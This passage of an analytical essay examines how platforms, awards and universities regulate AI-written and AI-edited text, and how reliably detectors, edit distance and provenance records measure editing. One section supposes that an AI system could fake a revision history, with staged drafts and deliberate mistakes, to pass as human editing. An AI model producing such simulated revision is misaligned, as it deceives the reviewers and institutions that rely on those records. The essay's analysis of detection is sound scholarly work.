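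The rulebook sets exact percentages for playing time, which is easy to measure. More than 66 percent of an album's playing time must be newly recorded, and featured artists generally need more than half the playing time to share in an album award. The Academy relies on judgment for AI, and reserves the right to ask for more information and to disqualify an entry "in the Academy's sole discretion". The Recording Academy's *Changes Reflect Annual Member-Driven Process And Today's Growing Music Ecosystem* (2026) lists the new rules for the 2027 awards, none of which concern AI. There seem to be no public reports of a disqualification under the existing AI rule.

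Bandcamp, an online shop where musicians sell directly to fans, set a much stricter rule on 13 January 2026. It banned music "generated wholly or in substantial part by AI", as CDM, a music technology site, reported the next day. It also banned any use of AI, however small, to impersonate other artists or styles. Bandcamp said it wanted fans to be confident that the music they found there "was created by humans".

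Bandcamp asks users to report music that appears to rely heavily on generative AI, and says it may remove music "on suspicion of being AI-generated". Suspicion is a low standard of proof for removing music that someone sells. *False Positives from AI Detection Tools Threaten the Indie Musicians* (Boisvert, 2026) reports that software has wrongly flagged the work of independent artists. CDM welcomed the ban but noted that Bandcamp had not defined generative AI. Composers have long sold music there made with random processes, and some have trained their own neural networks. A composer may spend months building a system that then generates every note, and the policy does not make clear whether that music is allowed.

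### A minimum for human work or a maximum for AI

The Recording Academy sets a minimum for human work, as American copyright law does. Bandcamp and the Authors Guild set a maximum for AI work. Amazon sets neither, and instead requires disclosure of any AI-created content but not of AI editing, however extensive.

None of these organisations sets a percentage for AI use, but percentages help show the difference between requiring a minimum of human work and setting a maximum for AI. Suppose one rule requires at least 5 percent human work and another allows at most 5 percent AI. The first accepts works that are up to 95 percent AI. A work that is half human and half AI therefore passes the first rule easily and fails the second by a wide margin, even though both treat 5 percent as trivial. Bandcamp's maximum is looser than the Guild's, since a "substantial part" is more than a trifling amount,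 but half a song would surely exceed it.

Human and AI contributions don't divide so neatly in practice. Suppose a person wrote a song's words and melody, and AI generated the singing and all the instruments. The songwriter could enter the song for a Grammy and would own the copyright in the words and melody, but Bandcamp would probably remove the recording because AI generated the audio that customers would be buying.

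The Academy can set a low minimum for human contribution because it gives awards to individuals for specific contributions, so it can honour the songwriter and give nothing for the AI voice. Bandcamp, by contrast, sells the whole track, and the Guild certifies the whole text, so a novelist who wrote ten chapters and generated the other ten cannot use the Human Authored mark for only the chapters they wrote.

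## Wikipedia, LessWrong and MSN on unreviewed AI text

Amazon and the Authors Guild rely mostly on what authors tell them about their use of AI. Anyone can add an article to Wikipedia without saying how they wrote it, so its volunteer editors usually have to judge AI use from the page itself. In August 2025 the English-language Wikipedia adopted a rule against unreviewed AI-written pages. A year later the rule also covered AI-written pages that someone had reviewed.

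### Signs that nobody checked the page

Wikipedia editors normally discuss an article for seven days before an administrator deletes it. In clear cases, such as vandalism or pure advertising, an administrator can delete it without discussion, which Wikipedia calls speedy deletion. The 2025 criterion, G15, extended this to "LLM-generated pages without human review". Wikipedia's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies* explains that G15 applied if only a language model could plausibly have written the page and an administrator could assume that it had not had reasonable human review.

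Wikipedia administrators can't watch a stranger review a text, so they looked for things a reviewer would have removed. One was a chatbot's remark to its user. Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* gives the examples "Here is your Wikipedia article on" and "Up to my last training update". According to Heise's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*, the rule's drafters reasoned that anyone who left such a phrase in had not even proofread the text. The other was a false citation, either to a paper that doesn't exist or to an unrelated one, such as research on beetles in an article about computer science.

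A leftover chatbot phrase is good evidence that nobody read the page attentively, but a false citation is evidence only that nobody looked up the source. Someone may still have polished every sentence. Wikipedia treated a false citation as proof of missing review, which means it expected reviewers to check facts, much as the European Commission now does.

Wikipedia's speedy deletion rule did not let administrators rely on writing style alone. *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content* mentions some of the habits that editors associate with chatbots, such as overusing "moreover" or calling things "breathtaking". Language models learned to write from human text, including Wikipedia, so people have the same habits.

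G15 was easy to evade, because deleting "Here is your Wikipedia article on" takes a second and makes the page look reviewed. Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing warns editors against removing those signs without looking into the deeper problems, since this could just make AI text harder to detect. It also warns that newer chatbots, which can search the web, may attribute a claim to a named source even if the source says nothing close to it. An administrator who sees a real, relevant source has no reason to suspect that nobody reviewed the page unless they read the source.

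### Why the rule changed from review to origin

A second rule followed an October 2025 request for comment, the process Wikipedia uses for site-wide decisions. The first version of Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models said only that editors should not use them to generate new articles "from scratch". Editors could still add an AI-written section to an existing article if they reviewed it. According to *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026), many editors saw this guideline as a placeholder.

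Wikipedia's current guideline on writing articles with large language models, which replaced an earlier one on 20 March 2026, prohibits using them "to generate or rewrite article content", in old articles as well as new ones. Editors approved it by 40 votes to 2, according to Quartz. That is a small turnout for such a broad rule, since 89 people took part in a 2026 discussion about adding a feature to the main page. Editors of the German-language Wikipedia were more divided, and passed their own ban in February with a majority of almost two-thirds, according to Heise's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

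The main objection to a rule about origin is that encyclopedia editors should judge a text by its accuracy, whoever wrote it. Wiki Education, a non-profit that helps students write for Wikipedia, at first took roughly this view. It says in *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* that AI use was not necessarily a problem if the content was accurate, because Wikipedia's editors routinely revise each other's style. It then ran 3,078 new articles from its programmes through Pangram, an AI detector, which flagged 178. About half of Wiki Education's staff spent a month of summer 2025 reviewing those articles.

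The time this took is a strong argument for the ban. Producing an AI article takes minutes, but checking one means reading every source it cites, and on Wikipedia volunteers who did not ask for the article have to do that work. Wikipedia's information page on large language models describes an informal social contract under which contributors put in significant effort so that others don't have to clean up after them. It also calls text that is 90 percent right and 10 percent false a huge problem for an encyclopedia. Under the ban, an editor who is nearly certain that AI wrote a passage can remove it without finding the false 10 percent. Anyone who wants to keep the passage has to show that it complies with Wikipedia's policies.

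However, proving that AI wrote a text is no easier than proving that nobody reviewed it. According to the information page, editors are often unsure where a text came from, and its example of a certain case is a person who says, when asked, that their articles are AI-generated. Under the guideline, editors need more than stylistic evidence before they impose sanctions, because some people write like language models. Someone who carefully cleans up an AI article is therefore about as hard to catch as before the ban. The ban's main effect is that an editor who admits to using AI can no longer save the text just by saying that they checked it.

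In August 2026 Wikipedia also changed its deletion criterion, G15. Czarking0, Mitchsavl and Barkeep49 (2026) report in *Again and Again*, a column in Wikipedia's own newspaper, that G15 now covers "Unambiguously LLM-generated pages" and lists more technical signs. They add that the discussion left some doubt about how the criterion applies to code. Administrators apparently no longer have to infer whether anyone reviewed the page. A leftover chatbot phrase still counts against a page, but now as evidence that an LLM wrote it.

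### Where review still counts on Wikipedia

The March 2026 guideline has two exceptions, and both require human review. The first lets editors use AI suggestions on their own writing, as long as the model adds no content of its own. The guideline initially allowed "refinements", but by 27 March it allowed only "basic copyedits", according to the text in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026). Making a paragraph clearer could count as a refinement, but it goes beyond a basic copyedit.

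The information page limits basic copyediting to fixing spelling, punctuation, formatting and the like, with an occasional small change of style, such as splitting an overlong sentence. Any real rephrasing counts as rewriting. A person still needs to check even small copyedits, because a model may split a sentence that is long for a good reason. Editors may also ask a model to point out problems, such as places where an article contradicts itself, and then make the changes themselves.

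The second exception is translation from another language's Wikipedia. The model may write every word of the English text, but someone who knows both languages must check it. According to Wikipedia's page on LLM-assisted translation, editors may keep a raw translation in their personal space or the draft area while they work on it, if they immediately tag it as needing this review. This is the clearest case in which Wikipedia still accepts AI wording because a person has reviewed it. A likely reason is that the reviewer can compare the translation with a complete original, which an article generated from a prompt doesn't have.

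Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content allows editors, in some circumstances, to undo a whole series of a person's edits without reviewing them. Editors must first have established that the person has a history of using AI, and the edits must match, in timing and pattern, ones that AI very likely wrote. Anyone may then restore the text if they take responsibility for it, check that the sources are reliable and support what the article says, and rework the text where necessary.

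A person who generates an article and checks every source has broken the guideline, but a second person who makes the same checks after its removal may restore much of the same wording. This difference is a little odd, but it can be defended. The first person may only claim to have checked the article, while the second does the checking openly, after other editors have raised concerns, and can expect sanctions for repeatedly restoring bad text.

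### LessWrong's demand for added value

LessWrong's policy of March 2025 was closer to an editing test. It told established users not to submit "unedited or lightly-edited LLM content" and required them to have "added significant value beyond what the AI produced" and to vouch for everything in the result. Its guideline was one minute per 50 words, or half an hour for a 1,500-word post, which LessWrong described as enough time to read the text several times and edit it significantly.

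First-time writers could not use AI text at all. The moderators check every new user's first submission and were getting four or five AI-written posts a day. One said they tried to spend only a few minutes on each newcomer and relied heavily on cues of style. The moderators refused to make exceptions for disabilities or for people writing in a second language. A non-native speaker objected that their ideas were entirely their own, but they needed a language model to check their grammar and could not guarantee the result wouldn't look like AI. A moderator replied that judging who deserved an exemption would be wholly impractical.

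Another commenter thought the policy had the wrong target. This commenter would want to read an entirely AI-generated post, with the model credited as the main author, if it passed every quality check and was as valuable as a human one. Someone replied that the AI posts people actually submitted were much worse on average, and that readers could get similar text by prompting a model themselves. Raemon, a moderator, added that somebody would have to check all the AI posts. The site already let in some weak human posts because checking them more closely took too much work, so Raemon guessed that AI posts would have to match at least the better half of users' work, and perhaps the top quarter, to be worth allowing.

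These replies were mostly about the models of early 2025, and they become weaker as models write better. Another reply, less dependent on quality, was that a person's writing is partly testimony. Readers want to learn what that person thinks, ask follow-up questions and hold them to their answers. An author who only approved a model's draft may not be able to explain the reasons for its claims.

### Why LessWrong gave up the editing test

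In March 2026 LessWrong replaced most of this policy. The moderators had found that nearly all of its effect came from one clause, which told authors not to use "the stereotypical writing style of an AI assistant". In practice this had become a ban on AI text, which LessWrong admits it enforced fairly consistently on new users but "very inconsistently" on existing ones. This is unsurprising, since moderators can recognize a cliché but can't tell how long an author spent editing or what the first draft looked like.

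LessWrong's new policy puts the argument about testimony first. Authors must place "LLM output" in a labelled block that names the model. This includes text that a model wrote and a person then revised, however heavily. It also includes human writing that a model has "substantially" edited, which the moderators explain in a footnote with "We'll know it when we see it." Human writing that a model has edited only lightly needs no label. LessWrong therefore kept a threshold for AI edits to human text but dropped the one for human edits to AI text, while Amazon has neither.

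The moderators gave a rougher guide in the comments, where light editing means changing a few scattered sentences and heavy editing means rewriting several sentences in a row or adding paragraphs. The site now automatically rejects posts that score too high on an AI detector, even from established users, but the detector doesn't score text inside the labelled blocks.

Neel Nanda, an AI researcher, tested how literally the LessWrong moderators meant their labelling rule. Nanda often dictates a rough draft, has the model Gemini rewrite it in the style of Nanda's past writing, and then edits the result by hand. Read literally, the rule would put several of Nanda's popular posts entirely in labelled blocks. The moderators looked at four of them and said that none needed a label. The detector had given each post a score of zero, and the moderators did not think the posts read like AI.

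Nanda suggested letting authors declare that they stand by a piece as much as if they had written it themselves. One moderator agreed that this was roughly the right standard but did not trust people to apply it, because even respected users had often misjudged their own posts. Instead, authors could ask the moderators to look at a heavily AI-edited post before publication. Moderator review is a more sensible test than the one in the written policy, but it scales badly, and ordinary users would not learn of it from the policy. The detector is a doubtful substitute, because a low score does not show that the author believes every sentence.

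### MSN's contractual guarantee

Microsoft requires news publishers that supply articles to MSN to guarantee in their contracts that they will not send any unreviewed AI-generated content. AI may draft an article, but the process must include "material human intervention", such as oversight and editing.

Microsoft defines that phrase loosely, as "humans providing input or feedback". It uses its own policy document as an example. The document would be unreviewed if someone had generated it from a single prompt and published it without further human involvement, but AI-assisted if a person had "reviewed, approved, and/or edited" it. Read literally, the "or" lets an editor approve 500 articles without opening any of them, which would not satisfy the European Commission. Microsoft also tells publishers to prepare AI articles with the same care as everything else they publish, so the standard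 varies with the publisher, and a careless website could meet it easily.

Microsoft's contract with MSN publishers matters more than the definition of unreviewed AI text, because Microsoft can demote or remove an article on suspicion and can suspend or drop its publisher. A publisher that earns money from MSN therefore has a reason to keep its promise even if Microsoft rarely checks. Wikipedia can block an account, but the person behind it may have little to lose.

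MSN prohibits some uses of AI even if an editor checks every word. Publishers may not use it to rewrite other outlets' news in bulk, or to rephrase a published article and put a new byline on it. MSN recommends that publishers label AI-assisted articles but does not yet require it.

### Accuracy, readers' time and trust

A rule meant to protect accuracy should depend on whether someone competent has checked the claims, not on who chose the words. LessWrong's 2026 policy instead exempts facts and arguments that an author found with AI's help, as long as the author wrote the text. One commenter objected that it was far more important to know whether AI had supplied the facts than whether it had written the words. Another, who was unsure about AI-assisted research, pointed to a post about solar storms that the moderators had promoted. Its author had used AI for some of the research, and a reader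 later reported that an expert considered the plasma physics "mostly wrong". A moderator conceded that the post had more errors than he would have liked, but tentatively thought it was a mistake to blame the use of AI. Microsoft, by contrast, says an article that a person wrote from AI research is AI-assisted and should carry a disclosure.

A fact-check is not enough if the aim is for readers to trust a human speaker. A LessWrong moderator gave the example of phrases like "I was surprised by X". If a model made up the surprise, the author can check every fact in the post and still mislead readers about what the author experienced. The moderator thought that "usually no amount of editing will restore meaningful testimony". That seems too strong, since an author who notices the invented surprise can delete it or replace it with a real one.

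This concern applies to the discussions in which Wikipedia's editors decide what articles should say, but hardly to the articles themselves, which have no single speaker. The information page says that comments in these discussions are not useful unless they represent a real person's thoughts, and that editors may strike out or hide obviously AI-generated ones. People may still use a model to check a comment's grammar or translate words they don't know, because the opinion remains their own.

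Checking facts and identifying who wrote the text do little to save readers' time. An accurate article can still be three times longer than it needs to be, and a person can write a tedious one without AI. LessWrong's old demand for "significant value" came closest to addressing this, but it required moderators to judge the worth of every post. The same policy also had a simpler solution, which let authors leave AI text unedited if they put it in a labelled section that was collapsed by default and the post made sense without it.

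## Whether editing can be measured and proved

Wikipedia's editors and LessWrong's moderators usually see only the finished text. Someone who also has the AI draft can compare the two word by word, so the amount of editing is easy to measure. With the word-level edit distance that Shan and colleagues use, the calculation is:

share changed = (insertions + deletions + substitutions) ÷ words in the longer version

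Suppose a model writes a 500-word article which concludes that a food supplement is safe in pregnancy, and four people each edit a copy.

| What the editor does | Edits | Longer version | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects five spellings | 5 | 500 words | 1.0% |
| Swaps 100 words for synonyms | 100 | 500 words | 20.0% |
| Inserts "not" before "safe" | 1 | 501 words | 0.2% |
| Adds 150 words of new argument | 150 | 650 words | 23.1% |

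The edit a pregnant reader most needs has the lowest score. The synonyms and the new argument have almost the same score, although only the argument is likely to add anything that copyright protects. A threshold of 22 percent would separate them, but only by chance. If the fourth editor had made the same argument in 120 words, the share would have been 19.4 percent, below the share for the synonyms.

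The percentage also depends on the denominator. Dividing the 150 new words by the original 500 gives 30 percent, so the fourth version would meet a rule requiring a quarter of the text to change on this calculation but fail it on the other. Moving a 100-word paragraph from the end to the beginning can count as 200 edits, or 40 percent, without adding any words.

Researchers have tried to weight edits by importance. *MindCopilot* (2026) argues that ordinary edit distance can give a factual correction the same weight as a trivial change of characters, and proposes a measure that gives more weight to changes to facts, methods and causal claims. That would help with small edits that change the meaning, such as inserting "not". But someone has to choose the weights, and a copyright office and a medical editor would choose differently.

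Even the more refined measures miss some edits. Bao and colleagues give a synonym a low score and an inserted word the maximum, but a deleted word gets no score because nothing remains in the text to mark. An editor who only deleted "not" from a sentence, reversing its meaning, would therefore be recorded as having made no edits.

### Distance and effort

Edit distance doesn't fully show a rule-maker how hard someone worked, because it measures only technical effort, such as keystrokes. Research on correcting machine translations separates this from the thinking involved and the time taken, according to *Time Is Effort* (2025).

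In *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance*, Devatine and Abraham (2024) tested how well compression-based edit distance predicts editing time. They had an AI model answer 200 French accounting questions, then gave the answers to four accounting experts along with correct reference material. Each expert edited all 200 answers, which produced 800 edited versions, each with a recorded editing time. The correlation between edit distance and time was 0.68, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

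One proposed measure of editing, based on file compression, counts how many new phrases a program needs to describe the edited text once it has the original, so moving a paragraph adds very little to the count. The measure's correlation with editing time was 0.71, and rose to 0.81 when the program also had the reference material that the experts could copy from. Adding that material lowered the correlation for ordinary edit distance to 0.59.

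A correlation of 0.81 is good enough to compare the average effort of two groups of editors, but not to judge whether one person worked hard enough, since about a third of the variation in editing time remains unexplained. The measure with the higher correlation also requires knowing what the editor copied from, which a moderator rarely does. On a second set of texts, edited by five professional translators, neither measure was clearly better, and both had correlations with time between 0.55 and 0.73.

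### Estimating the editing without the draft

Most people who have to apply an editing rule never see the first draft. Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025), in *EditLens*, trained a model to estimate from the edited version alone how much AI has changed a human text. Three of the four authors worked at Pangram Labs, which makes the detector that Wiki Education used. The team had commercial AI systems revise human texts from before the 2022 wave of language models, using a collection of 303 instructions. They then measured how far each revision had moved from its source and trained EditLens to predict that figure. It sorted texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated with 90.2 percent accuracy, compared with 74.7 percent for GPTZero, a commercial rival.

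Its ranking of edits is sensible. Among nine standard commands in the writing tool Grammarly, "Fix any mistakes" got the lowest scores, while "Summarize this" and "Make it more detailed" got the highest. The European Commission similarly exempts corrections from marking but not summaries.

However, the system's developers chose where trivial editing ends by looking at examples and setting a minimum below which, in their view, "the authorship is still entirely human". They also asked three people with long experience of AI text to pick the version with more AI editing in each of 100 pairs. Excluding ties, agreement among these judges and the automatic measure was 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People can therefore agree fairly well on which of two texts AI has edited more, but the judges did not assess how much AI editing is too much.

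Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, studied what happens when a detector has no category for light editing. They had five AI models polish 300 human texts to 11 different degrees. After discarding versions whose meaning had strayed from the original, they ran 14,713 polished texts through 12 detectors. In one "extremely minor" edit, a model added some commas and capitalised "Wednesday".

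GLTR, an older statistical detector, wrongly flagged 6.8 percent of the untouched human texts. After extremely minor polishing by GPT-4o, it flagged 40.9 percent. Among commercial detectors, ZeroGPT flagged 32 percent of the texts barely altered by Llama 2, Pangram 43 percent and GPTZero 65 percent. On average, the detectors flagged 45 percent of the texts with Llama 2's lightest edits, against 25 to 32 percent for the other models. Two students who made the same minor corrections could therefore get different verdicts because one used older software.

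AI had edited all these texts, so flagging one is a mistake only under a rule that allows light polishing. But the detectors were also poor at telling light polishing from heavy. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 10.1 percent of texts when AI had been told to change 1 percent of the words, and 9.6 percent when it had been told to change 75 percent. Detectors built for mixed text, such as EditLens, have since done much better, but a school may still be using an older one.

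A larger study from June 2026 suggests that AI editing is hardest to detect in the middle of the range between human and AI text. Bsharat, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark*, had AI edit 15,722 human documents in eight steps, raising the share of edited sentences from 15 percent to 100 percent. The detector Fast-DetectGPT flagged 19.7 percent of student essays at the first step but only 7.9 percent once AI had edited half the sentences. Another detector, RADAR, flagged under 1 percent of government reports even when AI had edited every sentence.

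The drop in the middle has two possible causes. Each step used a different kind of edit, and at the halfway point the AI was shortening sentences, which may hide its style better than polishing does. The researchers also counted a sentence as AI-edited if the model had rewritten it at all, so "50 percent AI" in their data could mean that far fewer than half the words changed.

### Human edits of AI text and AI edits of human text

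Amazon's rule depends on who wrote the first draft, which gets harder to tell as the editing increases. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) tested this with 936 human drafts, each edited by AI to three different degrees. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5 percent of the unedited drafts, the study's own detector caught 79 percent of fully AI-generated texts. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5 percent of the human drafts in which AI had changed 60 to 80 percent of the text, it caught only 52 percent of fully AI-generated texts.

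Li and colleagues built a detector to separate the two mixed classes, human text polished by AI and AI text "humanized" to hide its traces. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, it identified 84 percent of the first class and 75 percent of the second, a good result for a four-way choice. But when they tested it on a genre missing from its training data, the average across all four classes fell from 83 percent to between 31 and 76 percent, depending on the genre. They advise against acting on its results without a manual check.

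Detectors register AI edits to human text more reliably than human edits to AI text. Bao and colleagues compared 86 sets of human drafts, human revisions and AI revisions. Human revision barely changed the average AI score, while the AI revision scored higher than both human versions in every set. They then tested AI answers that human experts had edited. The score should fall after such an edit, but it fell in only 67 to 70 percent of cases, depending on how they had trained the detector. With EditLens, it fell in 89 percent of cases on a selection of similar texts. When professional writers did the editing, the score fell in 78 percent of cases with one version of Bao and colleagues' detector and 97 percent with the other.

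If a detector misses three in ten expert edits, its result is weak evidence for a person who says they rewrote an AI draft. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a review of earlier work on some 6,500 edited texts, reports that expert human editing makes AI text harder to detect, while text that a model has edited still does not pass as human. A low detection score could therefore mean that a person wrote the text or that a person edited AI output well. This is a problem under Amazon's rule, because a skilled editor can hide the text's origin, but not under a rule that exempts well-edited AI text, because the text should pass either way.

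Watermarks, which are statistical patterns that an AI system puts into its choice of words, solve these problems at best partly. *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the pattern can show what share of a mixed text came from the model. With some watermarking methods, the share cannot be calculated however much text is available, while others allow good estimates. Even a perfect estimate would not reflect how much the editor changed the meaning of the food supplement article by adding "not", because almost all the wording is still the model's.

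### Percentage limits

A percentage limit is more specific than a word such as "significant", but it can't be checked without a unit of measurement. The University of Idaho's *Use of AI-Generated Content Policy*, last updated in February 2026, allows course developers to generate up to 30 percent of a course's content with AI. It lists text, quiz questions, summaries and resource descriptions as content, but gives no unit for counting them.

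Suppose a professor writes ten lectures of 2,000 words each and has AI write 100 quiz questions of 40 words each. AI has written 4,000 of the 24,000 words, or 17 percent, which is well within the limit. If each lecture and each question counts as one item, AI has written 100 of the 110 items, or 91 percent. If the quizzes decide the whole grade, a student could reasonably say that AI wrote everything that counted toward it.

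The policy also doesn't say how to count AI text that the professor edits. If the professor changes a fifth of a 500-word AI summary, it could count as 500 AI words, 400, or none if the editing makes the summary the professor's own. The professor can also bring a course under the limit by adding human-written text. Adding 4,000 human words to a course with 4,000 AI words and 6,000 human words lowers the AI share from 40 to 29 percent without improving any of the AI material.

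Course creators must identify the AI-generated sections when they submit a course for internal review. A reviewer can add up the marked sections but has no obvious way to find unmarked ones. The policy's other requirements are more useful, especially those that creators check all AI material for accuracy and use it to supplement their own expertise. The 30 percent figure is mainly a rough guide to what "supplement" means.

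Many Chinese universities limit AI-generated text in student theses and use commercial detectors to measure it. Yicai Global's *Universities’ AI Detection Thresholds Draw Student Complaints Over False Positives* reports warning thresholds of 20 to 40 percent for undergraduates in the class of 2026, and often stricter ones for postgraduates. Because the detectors measure how much of the text resembles AI writing, the result may differ a lot from how much AI wrote.

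Peiyue Wu reports in Rest of World that a business student called Yanzi ran a thesis she had written herself through a detector, which marked more than 30 percent of it as AI-generated. She rewrote it line by line but still exceeded the limit, which was meant to reduce AI use. So four days before the deadline, she paid 16 yuan, about two dollars, to put it through an AI tool advertised as able to get text past detection.

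In *AIGC检测介入学位论文AI代写的技术审视与法理反思*, an article on detection and thesis ghostwriting, Wang (2026) notes that Chinese law treats ghostwriting as grounds for withholding or revoking a degree, and that universities generally use outside companies' detection results as their main benchmark. Nanjing University has urged its teachers not to rely on those results alone.

A detector with a low error rate can still lead to many false accusations if it checks enough texts. Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, claims to flag fewer than 1 percent of human texts wrongly, according to The Young Reporter, a publication at Hong Kong Baptist University. At a rate of 1 percent, a university that checked 10,000 honest essays would wrongly flag 100. OpenAI's detector wrongly flagged 9 percent of human texts, and the company withdrew it in 2023.

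### Drafts, logs and sworn statements

An accused student, or an illustrator suing over a copied picture, needs evidence of how the work was made, but every common form of that evidence can be lost or faked.

| Evidence | What it can show | How people lose it | How people fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved drafts | How the work changed between stages | Saving over the old file | Having AI write rougher "earlier" drafts |
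| Version history | When each passage appeared | Copying the text into a new file | Retyping AI text by hand |
| Prompt logs | What the person asked for and received | Deleting a chat or closing an account | Showing one chat and leaving out another |
| Provenance metadata | Which tools changed a file | Taking a screenshot | Forging or transplanting the record |
| Sworn statement | Who accepts responsibility | Rarely lost | Lying |

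Drafts are the weakest of these forms of evidence, because the person who wants to prove something usually controls both the files and their dates. Edit distance has the same problem, since someone who wants credit for heavy editing can ask a model for a clumsy version of the finished article and present that as the starting point. The distance between the two versions would be calculated correctly, but it wouldn't show how much editing the person did.

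Version history is stronger evidence if another company stores it, because the writer cannot easily change the timestamps. However, it shows only when text entered the document. A 1,500-word essay that appears in a single second was probably pasted in, but the writer may have typed it themselves in another program.

Prompt logs are the best evidence of what a model contributed, which is why Chinese judges value them highly. They record little of what the person did after leaving the chat. They also cannot rule out other AI use, since a student with a clean log from one chatbot may have used another.

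Provenance metadata works mainly for pictures, sound and video. C2PA, the main standard, attaches a signed record of the tools that made and changed a file, and tampering breaks the signature. But most social media platforms remove the record on upload, according to AI Central. It also reports a warning from Microsoft researchers that people can reverse the signal, making a real photograph look synthetic or a synthetic one look real. Ordinary text has even less protection, because copying and pasting a paragraph normally does not copy the file's metadata.

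Often the only evidence of how a work was edited is its creator's own statement. Stocksy, an agency that sells photographs and video, bans generative editing tools and admits that both detectors and human reviewers can make mistakes. When its editors see signs of manipulation, which traditional retouching can also leave, they ask the contributor to name the tools used. Bao and colleagues end their own paper by declaring that they used AI for tasks including translation and editing the manuscript for readability, and that they checked all of it by hand. Readers cannot confirm this, but they know who is responsible if it is false.

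A sworn statement proves very little about the editing. Its main value is that it can turn a vague failure to edit into a definite lie that carries a penalty. But honest people can also get such a statement wrong, especially if they wrote the work over several months and no longer remember which sentences a chatbot first wrote.

Two kinds of record together are much stronger evidence of editing than either alone. If a chatbot company's log shows a draft at 2:10, and a separate company's version history shows someone reworking that draft until 5:30, a forger would have had to spend most of the afternoon faking the edits.

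However, records help only if the author chooses to show them. An author who wants credit for editing can use them to answer Albe's objection, but they do not help a moderator who suspects that there was no editing when the author has no reason to cooperate.

### Token edits and simulated revision

Once people know how a rule measures editing, they can make edits just to satisfy it. If the rule requires changing 20 percent of the text, for example, they can use a program that replaces words with synonyms.

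Rewording can easily lower a detector score. Asia News Network's *Artificial intelligence usage on student theses debated in Chinese universities* describes a journalism student whose university set a 20 percent limit on the score. She had used AI to summarise her interviews, and she reduced her score from 24 percent to 3.8 percent by rewording the thesis. The reworded thesis still relied on AI's selection of what was important in those interviews.

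An AI system can also imitate revision. It could write a draft, leave it overnight, cut a paragraph, restore half of it and correct a few deliberate mistakes, all inside a program that records version history. A model can evidently also make its editing look more or less thorough on request. Devatine and Abraham had human experts and a model revise the same accounting answers. They instructed the model to edit normally, to keep the original structure, or to work as quickly as possible. The last two instructions produced edits about 19 to 25 percent smaller than the normal ones, by their measure.

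They did not test whether anyone could mistake these edits for a person's. The evidence so far suggests that a good detector could often tell the difference, since Bao and colleagues found that AI editing of AI text raised the average score while expert human editing lowered it. But those AI editors were not set up to pass as human, and a system trained to lower the score would be a much harder test.

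How much a model's simulated revision matters depends on the rule's purpose. If the model actually checks the facts as part of that revision, readers may still get an accurate article. But a rule meant to reward human creativity or hold someone accountable would fail, because its only evidence of a human contribution would be false.

### Vague standards and quick decisions

One reply is that courts have long applied standards nobody can measure, such as whether a driver took reasonable care or whether a copy is substantially similar to the original. American judges have asked since 1951 whether a variation is "merely trivial", and no court has needed a percentage to decide. Borderline cases are hard, but they are a minority. Anyone can see without a formula that correcting five spellings is trivial and that a complete rewrite is not.

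That is a good answer for a copyright court, because a judge hears both sides, can order them to produce their drafts, has months to decide and must give reasons that a higher court can review. Later judges have an example to follow. But the process is slow. Jason Allen applied to register his picture in September 2022 and was still waiting for a judge's ruling in May 2026.

Moderators have none of this. If a forum gets 1,000 posts a day and a moderator spends five minutes on each, checking them all takes about 83 hours, a full day's work for about ten people. The forum will probably use a detector to choose which posts to look at.

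Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 posts are unedited AI text, 200 are human posts that AI has lightly polished, which the forum allows, and 700 are entirely human. The detector catches 90 of the AI posts. It also wrongly flags 7 of the entirely human posts (1 percent) and 60 of the polished ones (30 percent). The 30 percent rate is slightly below the lowest that Saha and Feizi found for the three commercial detectors on text polished by Llama 2. If a moderator removed all 157 flagged posts, 67 of the removals (43 percent) would be mistakes, even though the detector wrongly flags only 1 percent of entirely human posts.

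Lawmakers often replace vague standards with numerical limits when officials must decide quickly. Most American states set a blood alcohol limit of 0.08 percent, so a police officer at the roadside does not have to judge whether a driver is too drunk to drive safely. The limit works because machines can measure alcohol reliably and more alcohol makes driving more dangerous. The share of edited words is neither reliably measurable nor a good guide to how much the editing matters, since detectors estimate it poorly and adding one "not" can matter more than replacing 100 words with synonyms.

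A vague standard can still work at scale if quick decisions are provisional. A moderator can hide a post, ask the author how they wrote it and leave the final decision to someone with more time. This is tolerable on a forum, where a wrongly hidden post may reappear the next day, but much less so for a student four days from a thesis deadline, who may not get a hearing in time.

Appeals also take work. If half of the 67 wrongly flagged authors appealed and each appeal took 20 minutes, the forum would need about 11 hours a day to hear them, not counting appeals from people who did break the rule. A volunteer site could reasonably decide that it doesn't have time for an editing test, and ban all AI text or require a label on it, however much someone has edited it. The site would still have to identify AI text, but not judge whether the editing was good enough.
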